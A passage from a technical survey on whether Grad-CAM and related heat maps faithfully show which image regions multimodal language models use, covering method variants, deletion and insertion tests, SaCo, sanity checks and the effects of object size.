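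A Grad-CAM program would draw a map even when a model's answer depends little on the image. On MMVP, a set of 300 questions about images that another model has trouble telling apart, blurring the picture lowered the probability of LLaVA-1.5's answer by less than 30% in about a quarter of cases. Xing and colleagues dropped these questions from their later analysis, reasoning that nobody can locate the visual evidence for an answer that doesn't depend on the image.

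The rule can also leave out words that the model got wrong. Suppose a model mentions a surfboard that isn't in the photograph because sentences about surfing usually include one. Blurring the photograph may hardly change the probability of "surfboard", so the rule would exclude that word. The map would then explain the other tokens, but not why the model mentioned a surfboard, which is what the reader wanted to know.

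### What 175 papers reported

In April 2026, Wall and colleagues searched for papers since 2021 that mentioned both Grad-CAM and vision transformers. They kept to two open collections of conference papers and the journal *IEEE Access*, screened about 550 candidates, and found 175 that had applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to a transformer. They then recorded what each paper cited for its method:

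| What the paper cited or explained | Papers |
|---|---|
| Only methods designed for convolutional networks | 101 |
| A justification of the adaptation, or explicit use of an earlier one | 26 |
| An earlier adaptation, without saying whether it was the one used | 18 |
| Only the pytorch-grad-cam library | 17 |
| Nothing | 13 |

Of the 26, half described their own method and half followed an existing one, most often ALBEF's. Wall and colleagues couldn't identify exactly where five of the 13 distinct methods took their numbers from.

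These gaps allow many different maps for the same model. ViT-B/16 has 12 layers, so six places to take the numbers from in each layer and two ways of weighting them give 144 maps. Plain attention weights add another 12, and varying the target score or the order of the ReLU would add more. Wall and colleagues put the total at well over 100 plausible maps for this model.

A published map labelled "Grad-CAM" is therefore one of many the paper could have shown. Unless the paper gives the layer, the source of the numbers, the weighting and the target score, a reader can't reproduce the map or say what its colours measure. If two papers show different maps for similar models, the difference may come from the software. Researchers can also pick the map that looks best, perhaps without noticing, and the reader will then see a plausible map whether or not the model used the right evidence.

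Dong and Crisan show how easily this can happen. They asked ChartGemma, a small model trained on charts, about Samsung's approximate share of the smartphone market. In layer 9, the map for the word "approximate" emphasised the width of the pie chart. In layer 11 that emphasis was gone and the text stood out more, and by layer 13 the model seemed to have located Samsung's slice. They found that layer 13 generally gave the clearest link to the final answer, and they concede that interpreting these maps can be "more of an art than a science". Someone who shows only layer 13 because it is the clearest has chosen the map for its plausibility.

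The audit covers only what papers report, so some researchers may have used a well-defined method in their code without describing it. Wall and colleagues also had to judge vague descriptions, and they didn't test whether any of the maps were faithful, so even a fully described map can be wrong. In 135 of the papers, the maps were only illustrations, but in the others, researchers used them for measurements or built them into a larger system, so an undocumented choice could also change the results.

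### Following information through the layers

A map from a single layer can't show where a token got its information. Chefer, Gur and Wolf proposed a remedy in *Generic Attention-Model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021). Their method keeps a table $R$ of how relevant each token is to every other and updates it layer by layer. At the start, each token is relevant only to itself. For every layer, the software multiplies the attention weights by their gradients, sets negative results to zero and averages over the heads. The resulting table $\bar{E}$ updates the relevance table:

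$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{E}R$$

For example, a model might have three tokens: a summary token, one from the man and one from the surf. In the first layer, the man's token has a gradient-weighted attention of 0.9 to the surf token. In the second, the summary token has a gradient-weighted attention of 0.5 to the man's token. A map made from the last layer alone gives the man 0.5 and the surf 0. The table $R$ also includes what the man's token took from the surf in the first layer, so the surf gets 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The man still gets 0.5 because his token also kept its own content.

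This method deals with the misplaced red patch from the start of this section, at least where attention caused the misplacement. It doesn't measure how the answer changes if the surf is removed from the image. Shen (2025) argues in *GLIMPSE* that the method breaks down in large multimodal language models, where the many layers amplify noise and the highlights fragment. The method also explains only one target at a time, so it needs some way to handle a whole sentence.

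GLIMPSE, Shen's own method, changes three parts of the calculation:

- It gives more weight to heads whose attention falls on entries with positive gradients, where Chefer and colleagues average all the heads equally.
- It weights each layer by the size of its gradients and by its depth, so later layers count for more unless the gradients strongly favour earlier ones.
- It makes a map for every token in the answer, with one backward pass each, and combines them in a weighted average.

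The depth rule is based on an assumption about where the useful information lies. Dong and Crisan found that the earlier layers of ChartGemma responded more to chart layout and later layers contributed less, so the rule may not suit every model.

GLIMPSE weights each token in its final average according to the token's relevance to the question and the model's confidence in it. The confidence part gives more weight to predictable tokens, such as the last piece of "Vinci", which Xing and colleagues' rule would discard. The two methods could therefore produce different maps for the same sentence even if the rest of the calculation were identical.

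Token Activation Map, another recent method, also works token by token. According to *Diffusion-CAM* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026), it tries to find interference, meaning highlights that come from other words in the prompt or answer and have little to do with the intended evidence. A map for "Leonardo", for instance, might include traces of what the model highlighted for "painting".

Zuo and colleagues developed Diffusion-CAM for multimodal language models that start with a masked answer and fill in its tokens in parallel over several rounds, rather than writing from left to right. The target score is the sum of the final logits for selected answer tokens. Diffusion-CAM takes the patch tokens from a middle layer, in a round when all the image tokens are still in the sequence. In LaViDa, one of these models, only the first round includes them all. The rest of the calculation follows ordinary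 Grad-CAM, with averaged gradients and a ReLU.

The map then goes through four clean-up steps. The first smooths isolated extreme values, and the second removes noise from the weaker areas while leaving the strongest unchanged. The third dims areas below a threshold, which Zuo and colleagues treat as background. If the map is irregular enough, a fourth step subtracts unusually strong values and highlights linked to repeated words such as "the".

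None of these steps gets new information from the model. They rely on assumptions about what a good map looks like, so they can make a map more plausible without making it more faithful. If the model used weak evidence spread across the water, the third step could dim that evidence on the map. The last step treats values more than two standard deviations above the map's average as possible interference, but a small region that determined the answer could also exceed that limit.

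## How can one test whether the model used the highlighted region?

Two standard tests alter the image and ask the model the same question again. A deletion test removes the highlighted parts of the image and measures how much the answer or its probability changes. An insertion test starts from an uninformative image, such as a completely blurred copy, then restores the highlighted parts and measures how much the answer's probability recovers.

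Some researchers remove a single region of fixed size. Xing and colleagues instead go through the whole image in steps. Their software ranks the pixels by their heat-map values, removes the brightest, runs the model, removes the next brightest, and continues until nothing is left. The scores form a curve, and the area under it is the map's deletion score. Restoring pixels in the same order gives the insertion score. To compare models, Xing and colleagues rescale the scores relative to those for the original and blurred images. If the original counts as 1 and the blurred image as 0, a map that finds the evidence might give these curves:

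| Share of the image removed or restored | Score after removal | Score after restoration |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 75% | 0 | 1 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

With straight lines between the points, the areas are 0.2 for deletion and 0.8 for insertion. A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

A map of random values would, on average, get the same score in the deletion and insertion tests, as long as both replace missing pixels in the same way, because removing a random 30% of the pixels produces the same kind of picture as restoring a random 70%. If a map's deletion score is higher than its insertion score, the regions that are dim on the map preserved the model's answer better than the bright regions did.

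### When the evidence appears twice

Suppose a photograph shows a bus with the number 42 on its front and again on its side, and someone asks for the number. The model might give "42" these probabilities:

| What the model sees | Probability of "42" |
|---|---|
| The whole photograph | 0.96 |
| Front number removed | 0.95 |
| Side number removed | 0.95 |
| Both numbers removed | 0.08 |
| Blurred photograph with only the front number restored | 0.93 |

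If a bus shows its number on both the front and the side, the front number is sufficient for the answer but not necessary, because the model can read either one. If a map highlights only the front number, removing that region changes almost nothing, so the map fails the deletion test even though the model may well have read the number there. A region can also be necessary but not sufficient. For example, to tell whether two buses have the same colour, the model needs to see both.

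Removing pixels step by step, in the order the heat map ranks them, only partly solves the problem of duplicate evidence. If the same number appears on the front and side of an object, a map that ranks both at the top gets a steep deletion curve. If the map highlights only the front number, the curve stays flat until the removal reaches the side number. The test therefore favours maps that show every copy of the evidence, and it doesn't show which copy the model relied on when it had both.

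According to *AnswerMap*, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Visual attention faithfulness in vision-language models is heterogeneous* that attention is more faithful for some inputs than for others. For many inputs, no single region with high attention was necessary for the answer. Duplicated evidence would produce that pattern, but so would an answer that came from the language prior. A deletion score averaged over a whole dataset mixes these inputs with others where one region determined the answer, so it is weak evidence about any particular photograph.

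Painting out the surfer creates another difficulty, because "No" becomes a reasonable answer when nobody is riding the waves. If the model still answers "No", its answer may never have depended on the man, or it may now reflect his absence. Removing the water is more informative, because the man is still there to ask about.

### Pictures unlike the training data

The main objection to these tests is that models are trained on ordinary photographs, which don't have greyed-out regions. When deleting a region changes the answer, the cause may be the lost evidence or the unfamiliar look of the damaged picture.

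In one example from *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) tested an image classifier on a photograph of a linnet, a small bird. They removed the pixels in ten steps, following three maps, one of which was random. For all three, the probability of "linnet" had dropped by more than 0.9 once 30% of the pixels were gone, and it hardly changed after that. The random map therefore got a high score on a standard deletion measure. Wu and colleagues suggest that the probability may fall so steeply because the altered pictures no longer resemble the training data.

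One can mask the highlighted region and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from masking a random region of the same size. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) uses this control to test the attention map of a visual grounder, a part of the model that locates evidence in the image. On V\* Bench, a VQA test, the paper reports an accuracy of 83.8% on whole images, 77.7% with random regions masked, and 36.5% with the same number of highlighted regions masked. Masking alone seems to lower accuracy by about 6 points, and masking the highlighted regions instead of random ones lowers it by another 41. This is good evidence that the model needed the highlighted regions.

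Masking random regions is a weak control because many of them fall on sky or pavement, while almost any heat map falls mostly on objects. Even a map that highlighted the most eye-catching object, whatever the question, might do much better than random. A stricter control would mask a different object of the same size, or the region that a competing map highlights.

One can also repeat the test with several kinds of filling for the removed pixels, since each has its own weakness. Grey paint removes colour but leaves sharp edges, and a grey hole in the shape of a surfer still suggests a surfer. Blurring avoids the sharp edges but keeps the colour. A blurred fire hydrant is still red, so blurring may not remove the evidence for a question about its colour.

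The choice of uninformative image used as filling can change the insertion and deletion scores a lot. Xing and colleagues tried three with their mapping method on LLaVA-1.5. On the MMVP questions, the insertion score was 0.811 with a blurred image, 0.696 with random noise and 0.644 with a blank image. The deletion scores were closer together, at 0.366, 0.381 and 0.407 in the same order. Their method also uses the uninformative image to make the map, so some of the difference may come from the maps. Either way, scores from papers that used different fillings aren't comparable.

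Image-editing software can change a region without leaving a hole. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses such software to test the written explanations that models give for their answers. A language model picks out the visual details mentioned in an explanation, an editing model changes them in the picture, and a judge scores whether the new answer and explanation fit the edited picture. The same approach could test a heat map. For the surfer, someone could replace the waves with sand and see whether the answer changes to match. The edited picture would look like a photograph, but the editing model might also alter parts that should stay the same.

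### Removing one part at a time

Wu and colleagues also criticize stepwise deletion for mixing up the effects of different regions. By the time the software removes the dimmest tenth of the image, the other nine tenths are already gone, so the test can't show the effect of the dimmest tenth alone. The order of removal also affects the results. In their experiments, the integrated gradients method did best on three measures that remove the brightest pixels first and worst on one that removes the dimmest first.

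Their alternative, SaCo (salience-guided faithfulness coefficient), sorts the pixels by brightness into $K$ groups of equal size, usually ten. The software replaces one group at a time with the image's average value and restores it before moving on to the next. Let $s_i$ be the total heat-map value of group $i$, and $d_i$ the drop in the probability of the model's answer when that group alone is missing. For every pair with $s_i \ge s_j$, removing the brighter group should do at least as much damage. The pair gets a weight:

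$$w_{ij} = \begin{cases} s_i - s_j & \text{if } d_i \ge d_j \\ -(s_i - s_j) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad F = \frac{\sum w_{ij}}{\sum |w_{ij}|}$$

The score $F$ runs from −1 to 1. For example, three groups might have heat-map totals of 6, 3 and 1 and cause drops of 0.1, 0.5 and 0. The brightest group should have caused a larger drop than the middle one but didn't, so that pair contributes −3. The other two pairs contribute 5 and 2, so $F$ is 4/10, or 0.4.

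A random map scores about zero, which gives the scale a clear floor. With the older measures, random maps sometimes beat recent methods. Wu and colleagues applied SaCo to ten mapping methods on three vision transformer classifiers, using ImageNet photographs. These are some of the averages for ten groups:

| Method | SaCo score |
|---|---|
| Chefer, Gur and Wolf's method of following relevance through the layers | 0.456 |
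| Attention weights combined across layers | 0.245 |
| Attention weights from the last layer | 0.184 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.114 |

Grad-CAM did only slightly better than chance, but this was a version that Chefer's team had improvised from the last layer's attention weights. Another of Wu and colleagues' variants scored 0.378. Both use the last layer's attention weights and gradients, so the difference presumably comes from how they combine them. The low score is therefore evidence against one version of Grad-CAM on image classifiers, and other versions might do better.

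If the two numbers on the bus fall in different groups, SaCo gives little credit to a map that correctly highlights both, because removing either group alone hardly changes the answer. Stepwise deletion handles this case better because it eventually removes both numbers. SaCo also replaces the removed pixels with an average value, so the model still sees damaged pictures, though only a tenth of the pixels are missing at any time.

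### Randomising the model's weights

An older check changes the model instead of the photograph. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, with random numbers. They started with the layer nearest the output and worked back until no learned weights remained, making new heat maps at each stage. If a map looks the same for a trained network and a random one, it can't explain what the trained network does.

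Adebayo and colleagues counted Grad-CAM as passing because its maps changed. Guided Grad-CAM failed because its pictures stayed almost the same throughout. This sharper variant multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the map from another gradient method, guided backpropagation. Its pictures looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in an image without using any model. People find such pictures convincing because they usually include the main object's outlines.

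In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues trained small networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could learn only by memorizing them. Grad-CAM maps from these networks differed from maps from normally trained networks and were more broken up.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps before and after randomisation using several measures, and Grad-CAM passed more clearly on some than on others. On the structural similarity index, it scored close to the two methods that failed, which means that its maps stayed fairly similar while the network lost what it had learned.

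Even a clear pass shows only that the map depends on the model's learned weights. A program that used the weights to seed a random picture would also pass, because its picture would change whenever the weights did. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the check as a necessary condition. The check can't catch an error like the coloured dead strip, because Grad-CAM's map of that classifier also depended on the weights. Adebayo and colleagues hoped their work would be a step towards stricter evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

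### Grad-CAM against a map made for the test

Xing and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests on Grad-CAM maps for multimodal language models answering questions about images, so their results are more relevant here than those for classifiers. They compared Grad-CAM with Chefer, Gur and Wolf's method, another gradient method called IIA, and their own method.

They kept only the questions on which every model clearly depended on the image, 35% of MMVP and similar or somewhat larger shares of two other sets. They also turned multiple-choice questions into open ones, and they used their target score based on image-dependent tokens. These are the results on MMVP:

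| Model | Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Grad-CAM | 0.679 | 0.441 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Chefer, Gur and Wolf | 0.778 | 0.418 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | IIA | 0.401 | 0.805 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Xing and colleagues | 0.366 | 0.811 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Grad-CAM | 0.341 | 0.501 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Chefer, Gur and Wolf | 0.528 | 0.589 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | IIA | 0.576 | 0.551 |
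| LLaVA-OneVision | Xing and colleagues | 0.305 | 0.778 |

For LLaVA-1.5, Grad-CAM's deletion score is well above its insertion score, as it is on the other three sets of questions. If both tests used the same blurred filling, Grad-CAM did worse than a random map would on average. The parts of the image that Grad-CAM left dim preserved the answer better than the parts it coloured. Someone using this version of Grad-CAM to see where LLaVA-1.5 got its answers would often have looked in the wrong place.

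With LLaVA-OneVision, Grad-CAM did much better. Its deletion score was close to that of Xing and colleagues' method, so removing its bright regions lowered the answer's probability almost as quickly. But restoring them brought back much less of that probability, 0.501 against 0.778. Perhaps the maps found only some of the evidence the model needed.

Xing and colleagues' method has an advantage in this comparison because it searches for the map that does best on nearly the same two quantities. Starting from a blurred copy of the image, the software adjusts the map $H$ to minimise

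$$f(\text{image with } H \text{ blurred}) - f(\text{blurred image with } H \text{ restored}) + \text{penalties}$$

where $f$ is the target score. The penalties discourage maps that cover too much of the image or have ragged shapes. A map from this search ought to win deletion and insertion tests, and its win isn't independent evidence of faithfulness. The scores are still useful as a rough guide to what a map can achieve. On LLaVA-1.5, they show that a much better map than Grad-CAM's existed, so the model's answers did depend on regions that a map could have shown.

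The search also takes about 7.4 seconds per question on average, and it may not work when blurring the whole image hardly changes the answer's score. Xing and colleagues don't specify which layer their Grad-CAM maps came from or how they weighted the gradients. A different version of Grad-CAM might have done better on LLaVA-1.5, or worse on LLaVA-OneVision.

### Asking the model about strips of the image

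*AnswerMap* builds a map without gradients or attention weights. It cuts the image into eight horizontal and eight vertical strips, shows the model one strip at a time, and asks whether the thing in the user's query is there. Each strip's score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no", and each cell's score is the product of its row and column scores. If a row gets 0.9 and a column gets 0.8, the cell where they cross gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The map takes 16 runs of the model, while occlusion, which greys out one cell of the same grid at a time and measures the effect, takes 65.

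Occlusion measures whether a cell is necessary given the rest of the image, so it would miss both numbers on the bus. Both numbers could score highly when each strip is tested on its own, because that test measures whether the strip is sufficient.

*AnswerMap* proposes two tests for any map. One is the agreement test, which has the model point at the object described in the query and then checks whether the map is bright there. On 800 descriptions of objects in photographs, the paper's own map was brighter at the model's chosen point than at a random cell 82% of the time, where chance is 50%. The figure was 66% for gradient relevancy (Chefer, Gur and Wolf's method), 65% for occlusion and 38% for attention weights from the best layer. But both the pointing and the strip questions require the model to locate an object. High agreement therefore means that the model locates the object consistently,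 but it doesn't show that the model uses that region to answer a question.

The deletion test is more relevant to VQA. It greys out the brightest eight of the 64 cells and counts how many correct answers change. TextVQA asks about writing in photographs, and GQA asks mainly about objects and their relations. With Qwen3-VL-4B, a small multimodal language model, the shares of correct answers that changed were:

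| Region removed | TextVQA, grey | TextVQA, blurred | GQA, grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 53.4% | 54.0% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | 48.8% | 49.0% | 18.2% |
| Gradient relevancy | 36.8% | 36.5% | 17.1% |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8% | 19.3% | 3.0% |
| Random | 8.2% | 8.7% | 4.5% |

Grey and blurred fillings gave nearly the same results, so the sharp edges of the grey cells probably don't explain those results. AnswerMap's lead over occlusion is less certain, because it was under one percentage point on three other models, though AnswerMap needed only a quarter as many queries as occlusion.

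The low figures for attention may arise because a map of the raw weights can be brightest on tokens that contribute little. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) measured the attention that Qwen3-VL-8B, a larger model from the same family, gave to the image at one layer. The sinks received 70% of it, but their contribution was only 11% as large as the attention step's full output. Attention doesn't always fail, though. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that the deep layers of several models focus on the regions with the evidence, and the visual grounder on V\* Bench passed its deletion test easily.

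*AnswerMap* did not test Grad-CAM, and the result for gradient relevancy is a poor substitute. Wu and colleagues found gradient relevancy far more faithful than Grad-CAM on image classifiers, while Xing and colleagues found it slightly worse on LLaVA-1.5. There is no good reason to assume either ranking holds for Qwen3-VL.

A changed answer in the deletion test doesn't prove that the model needed the deleted region to reach its original answer. *AnswerMap* also removed the whole image, to find the questions that the model could answer correctly without it. On TextVQA, greying out only the AnswerMap region changed 22.0% of those answers, against 2.4% for a random region. So the model sometimes answered correctly with no image but changed its answer when only part of the image was hidden. With one sign hidden, for example, it may have read another sign instead of relying on a good guess.

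AnswerMap maps, like the matching-score maps for ALBEF and BLIP, are the same whatever the model answers, because the strip questions never include its answer. AnswerMap maps do well on TextVQA and GQA partly because the deletion tests there include only correct answers, which tend to depend on the region the question is about. Those tests give no evidence that the map shows what a wrong answer depended on.

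### Hallucinated objects and close-ups

*AnswerMap* does include wrong answers in a separate experiment on object hallucination. The experiment uses POPE, a set of questions about whether a named object is in a photograph. The model answered yes 4,006 times, and 223 of those answers were wrong. The map's highest value before rescaling was usually lower for the wrong answers. Given one correct and one wrong "yes", picking the one with the lower value would identify the wrong answer about 83% of the time.

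| The model's "yes" | Changed after removing the map's region | Changed after removing a random region |
|---|---|---|
| Object present | 41.0% | 1.4% |
| Object absent | 69.5% | 11.2% |

The second row suggests that a hallucinated claim can depend on a particular region, although *AnswerMap* describes such a claim as "anchored nowhere". If most of these answers changed when one region was missing, they probably depended on something in it, perhaps an object that resembled the named one. The figures for random regions show that these answers were also more fragile in general. When a hallucination comes from misreading a particular part of the image, a heat map of that part could be faithful.

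The last experiment gave the model the full image and a close-up of the map's brightest region. On 500 TextVQA questions, this raised accuracy from 91.6% to 92.4%, while a random close-up lowered it to 89.0%. Without a close-up, the model got only 42 questions wrong. *AnswerMap* reports that the map's close-up "fixes half of the model's wrong answers", but random close-ups fixed 38% of them, a difference of about five questions. The map's close-up also made 4% of the right answers wrong, which cancelled most of the gain.

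Because the method uses strips, it needs a model that accepts long, thin images, and it fails when the strips are too narrow for the model to recognise what is in them. The map can also highlight empty parts of a photograph. If the query matches one surfer at top left and another at bottom right, the top and bottom rows and the left and right columns all get a "yes". Multiplying the row and column results makes all four corners bright, including the two with nobody in them.

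## How do object size and background change the map?

Multimodal language models often shrink a photograph before processing it, which can leave a small object with very few pixels. LLaVA-1.5, for example, takes images of 336 by 336 pixels and divides them into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 pixels wide. Suppose a square photograph 1,344 pixels wide includes a square street sign 56 pixels wide. Shrinking the photograph to a quarter of its width leaves the sign 14 pixels wide, so it fills a single patch if it lines up with the grid and otherwise extends over two or four.

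A heat map with one value per patch can't separate the sign from a strip of wall in the same patch. The model may also be unable to read the sign, because 14 pixels leave little room for a word. These limits are separate, so a map can be bright in the right place even when the model misreads the sign.

### What enlarging does to a small object

If the answer depended only on the sign, a faithful map would have one bright cell and 575 zeros. Enlarging and blending the map would turn that cell into a blurred spot 112 pixels wide, twice the width of the sign, with almost half of its brightness falling on the surroundings.

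Convolutional models have coarser grids. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 14 by 14 cells, and *Towards Causal VQA* (Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz, 2019) tested a VQA model with only 7 by 7. The table shows how one bright cell would look on each grid if the sign were in the middle of the cell and the software interpolated linearly between cell centres.

| Grid | Width of a cell in the photograph | Width of the enlarged spot | Share of brightness on the sign |
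|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 24 | 56 pixels | 112 pixels | 56% |
| 14 × 14 | 96 pixels | 192 pixels | 25% |
| 7 × 7 | 192 pixels | 384 pixels | 7% |

All three maps are as faithful as their grids allow. On the 24 by 24 grid, an object 560 pixels wide would keep about 95% of the brightness, because only its edges blur. A reader would see a tight map for a bus and a vague one for a sign, even if the model relied equally on both. The bus would also score higher on any measure of plausibility that compares the map with the object's outline.

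### Averaged gradients favour large areas

Grad-CAM can also make a large area look more important than it was. Suppose that, on a 14 by 14 grid, one filter responds only to the sign, which fills one cell, and another responds to a wall, which fills 98 cells. Each response is 1. The gradient is 4 in the sign's cell for the first filter, 4/98 in each wall cell for the second, and zero elsewhere for both. If the logit is a weighted sum of the responses, the sign and the wall each contribute 4 to it.

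Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all 196 cells, which gives both filters a weight of 4/196. Every wall cell is then as bright as the sign's cell, so the wall gets 98 times as much colour in total. HiResCAM would make the sign's cell 98 times as bright as each wall cell, so the two areas would have equal totals. This distortion in Grad-CAM may be one reason the workers in Draelos and Carin's comparison usually found its highlight bigger.

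### Small writing and wrong answers

Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, measured how accuracy depends on the size of the written answer in the image. They grouped TextVQA questions by how much of the image the answer's bounding box covered. The box covered less than 0.5% of the image in the small group, 0.5% to 5% in the medium group, and at least 5% in the large group. The street sign in the example above covers 0.17%.

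| Model | Small | Medium | Large | Small, with close-up | Medium, with close-up | Large, with close-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12.13% | 19.57% | 36.32% | 55.76% | 52.02% | 45.73% |
| InstructBLIP | 21.79% | 30.58% | 45.30% | 69.60% | 61.56% | 53.39% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.38% | 47.74% | 50.65% | 69.95% | 65.36% | 56.96% |
| Qwen-VL | 56.42% | 65.09% | 68.60% | 70.35% | 75.49% | 71.05% |
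| GPT-4o | 65.76% | 72.81% | 69.17% | 75.63% | 81.32% | 71.72% |

Without a close-up, every model did worse on the small group than on the large one, although the gap was only about 3 points for GPT-4o. This is a correlation, and small writing may also be harder to read for other reasons, such as poor focus. To test the effect of size, Zhang and colleagues cut out the smallest square containing the answer, enlarged it to the model's input size, and gave it to the model along with the whole photograph. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose by about 31 points on the small group and 6 on the large one.

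This is good evidence that small size causes errors, but the close-up also singles out the part of the photograph that matters. That may be why every model except Qwen-VL did better on the small group than on the large group once it had the close-ups. If size had been the only problem, the close-ups should have made the groups about equal. A close-up of large writing repeats much of the photograph and singles out little. Marking the region with a box, without enlarging it, would help separate the two effects.

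Some of the wrong answers were nearly right. BLIP-2 read "moma" as "ama". When asked what type of bird was in a photograph, it answered "white", but after Zhang and colleagues zoomed in, it answered "egret". In both cases the model seems to have used the right region without enough detail.

### Attention in the right place, with the wrong answer

To find out whether this was common, Zhang and colleagues examined the attention weights of the four models other than GPT-4o. They averaged the weights between the position where the answer starts and each image patch across the attention heads. They then divided each patch's average by its average for a generic instruction, "Write a general description of the image." The result, which they call relative attention, is high where a patch receives more attention for the question than for the generic instruction.

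For each photograph, they added up the relative attention inside the box around the answer and divided it by the average for all boxes of that size. A ratio of 1 means the answer's box received no more attention than the average box. In most layers of all four models, the average ratio was well above 1, and it was similar for right and wrong answers.

So a model can attend to small writing and still give the wrong answer about it. A wrong answer often doesn't mean that the model used the wrong part of the image. However, a high ratio doesn't mean that the box was the brightest part of the picture, and attention weights alone can't show that the model used it. Zhang and colleagues didn't make Grad-CAM maps for these questions, so one for the same wrong answer could be bright somewhere else.

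### Choosing a close-up with gradients

Larger input images would help with small objects, but doubling the width and height gives four times as many patches and makes the attention calculation about 16 times as large. Zhang and colleagues instead used maps from inside the model to choose one region to enlarge. *Towards Perceiving Small Visual Details in Zero-shot Visual Question Answering* (2023), by Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, tested an early version of this method on BLIP-2.

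One of their maps uses gradient-weighted attention. It combines attention weights and gradients in much the same way as the word-by-word maps for ALBEF and BLIP. The target score is the log probability of the answer's most probable first token. Another map uses the gradient of the same score with respect to the pixels.

To turn a map into a close-up, the software slides windows of several sizes over the image and finds the brightest position for each. It then chooses the window that stands out most from its neighbouring positions. These are LLaVA-1.5's accuracies with the different close-ups:

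| How the close-up was chosen | TextVQA | V\* Bench | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No close-up | 47.80% | 42.41% | 60.48% |
| Relative attention | 55.17% | 62.30% | 60.97% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 56.06% | 57.07% | 60.98% |
| Pixel gradients | 51.67% | 46.07% | 60.54% |

Close-ups helped a lot on TextVQA and V\* Bench, where many questions concern small details, and very little on GQA, where most of the objects are large. On TextVQA, close-ups made from the gradient-weighted map added about 8 points. Those made from the annotations added roughly twice as much, so the map probably missed the writing in many photographs. Zhang and colleagues also say that close-ups help less with counting and relations between objects, since a single window can't cover several separate places.

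The smallest window is as wide as the model's input, which is 336 pixels for LLaVA-1.5. In the example photograph, a window of that size would restore the sign to its original 56 pixels, so it would cover 16 patches instead of one. The map doesn't have to be precise, because the window can be off by 140 pixels in any direction and still contain the whole sign. This tolerance may explain why the choice of layer mattered so little. In the results table, averaging the gradient-weighted map over all layers changed accuracy by less than a point, though the paper's text gives a drop of about 3.5 points.

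Map resolution affected accuracy on V\* Bench, where the photographs are very large. Zhang and colleagues split each photograph into blocks, made a map for each block and joined the maps together. With gradient-weighted close-ups, this finer map raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy to 57.07%, from 49.74% with a map made from the whole shrunken photograph, but lowered InstructBLIP's from 42.41% to 37.70%.

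If a close-up of the region the map highlights helps the model answer, that region contains useful evidence, but the original answer may not have depended on it. A helpful close-up is therefore weaker evidence of faithfulness than a deletion test.

### How small is too small?

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations*, tested 21 multimodal language models on pictures with controlled changes to an object's size, position, rotation and background. The tasks were simple, such as naming the object or giving the direction of an arrow, but many models did badly. In the size tests, most models named the right object less than 20% of the time.

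Fan and colleagues found that LLaVA's accuracy fell as the object shrank, and levelled off at its lowest point once the object covered about 1/100 of the image. An object of that size still covers almost six patches on LLaVA-1.5's grid, so a map could show roughly where the object was even though the model could no longer recognise it reliably.

The threshold doesn't apply to every task. In Zhang and colleagues' small group, the text always covered less than 1/200 of the image, but LLaVA-1.5 still answered 39% of those questions correctly. Its training on TextVQA probably helped.

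Models can also fail for reasons other than a lack of pixels. Fan and colleagues trained simple classifiers to name the object from the numbers inside LLaVA-1.5. A classifier using the image encoder's output was right 44.2% of the time. One using the output of the projector, which converts the encoder's output into tokens for the language model, was right only 3.2% of the time. The pictures varied in more than size, but the results show that a model can lose information about an object after its image encoder has captured it.

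### Do models favour large objects?

*On the Cognition of Visual Question Answering Models and Human Intelligence* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) asked 21 people 20 questions about five photographs, had them select the regions that caught their attention, and compared those regions with the attention weights of an older VQA model. Before seeing a question, people were drawn to meaningful things such as faces, while the model tended to attend to the largest object. But people also attended to large objects in focus. Five photographs are also too few to generalize from.

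A much larger study reached a similar result by removing objects. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, used image-editing software to make 1,306 altered versions of 307 photographs, each with one object missing. They asked 227 people and 19 models to describe the pictures. For each model, they collected five descriptions of the original and five of the altered version, converted them into vectors and measured how similar the two sets were. They took lower similarity to mean that the missing object was more important.

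Object size was more strongly linked to importance for the models than for people. In one scene, people's descriptions changed most when a fishing rod was missing, because what had looked like fishing equipment now looked like rubbish. The models' descriptions changed more when a larger white bird was missing. Models whose sensitivity to size differed most from people's also tended to be worse at identifying the object people found most important (correlation −0.61).

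Removing a bigger object also leaves a bigger area for the software to fill in, and models may detect traces of the editing that people miss. Wen and colleagues report that further checks ruled this out as the cause of the gap between models and people. However, the task was to describe a scene, and a question about the fishing rod could lead a model to use it despite its size.

### Bright spots on empty background

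Sometimes a map is bright on a piece of wall or sky that has nothing to do with the answer. In maps made from attention weights, this may be an attention sink. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found that LLaVA-1.5 and similar models give large attention weights to the same few irrelevant patches, mostly in the background, whichever word they are processing. In one photograph, these patches were bright for both "knife" and "cup".

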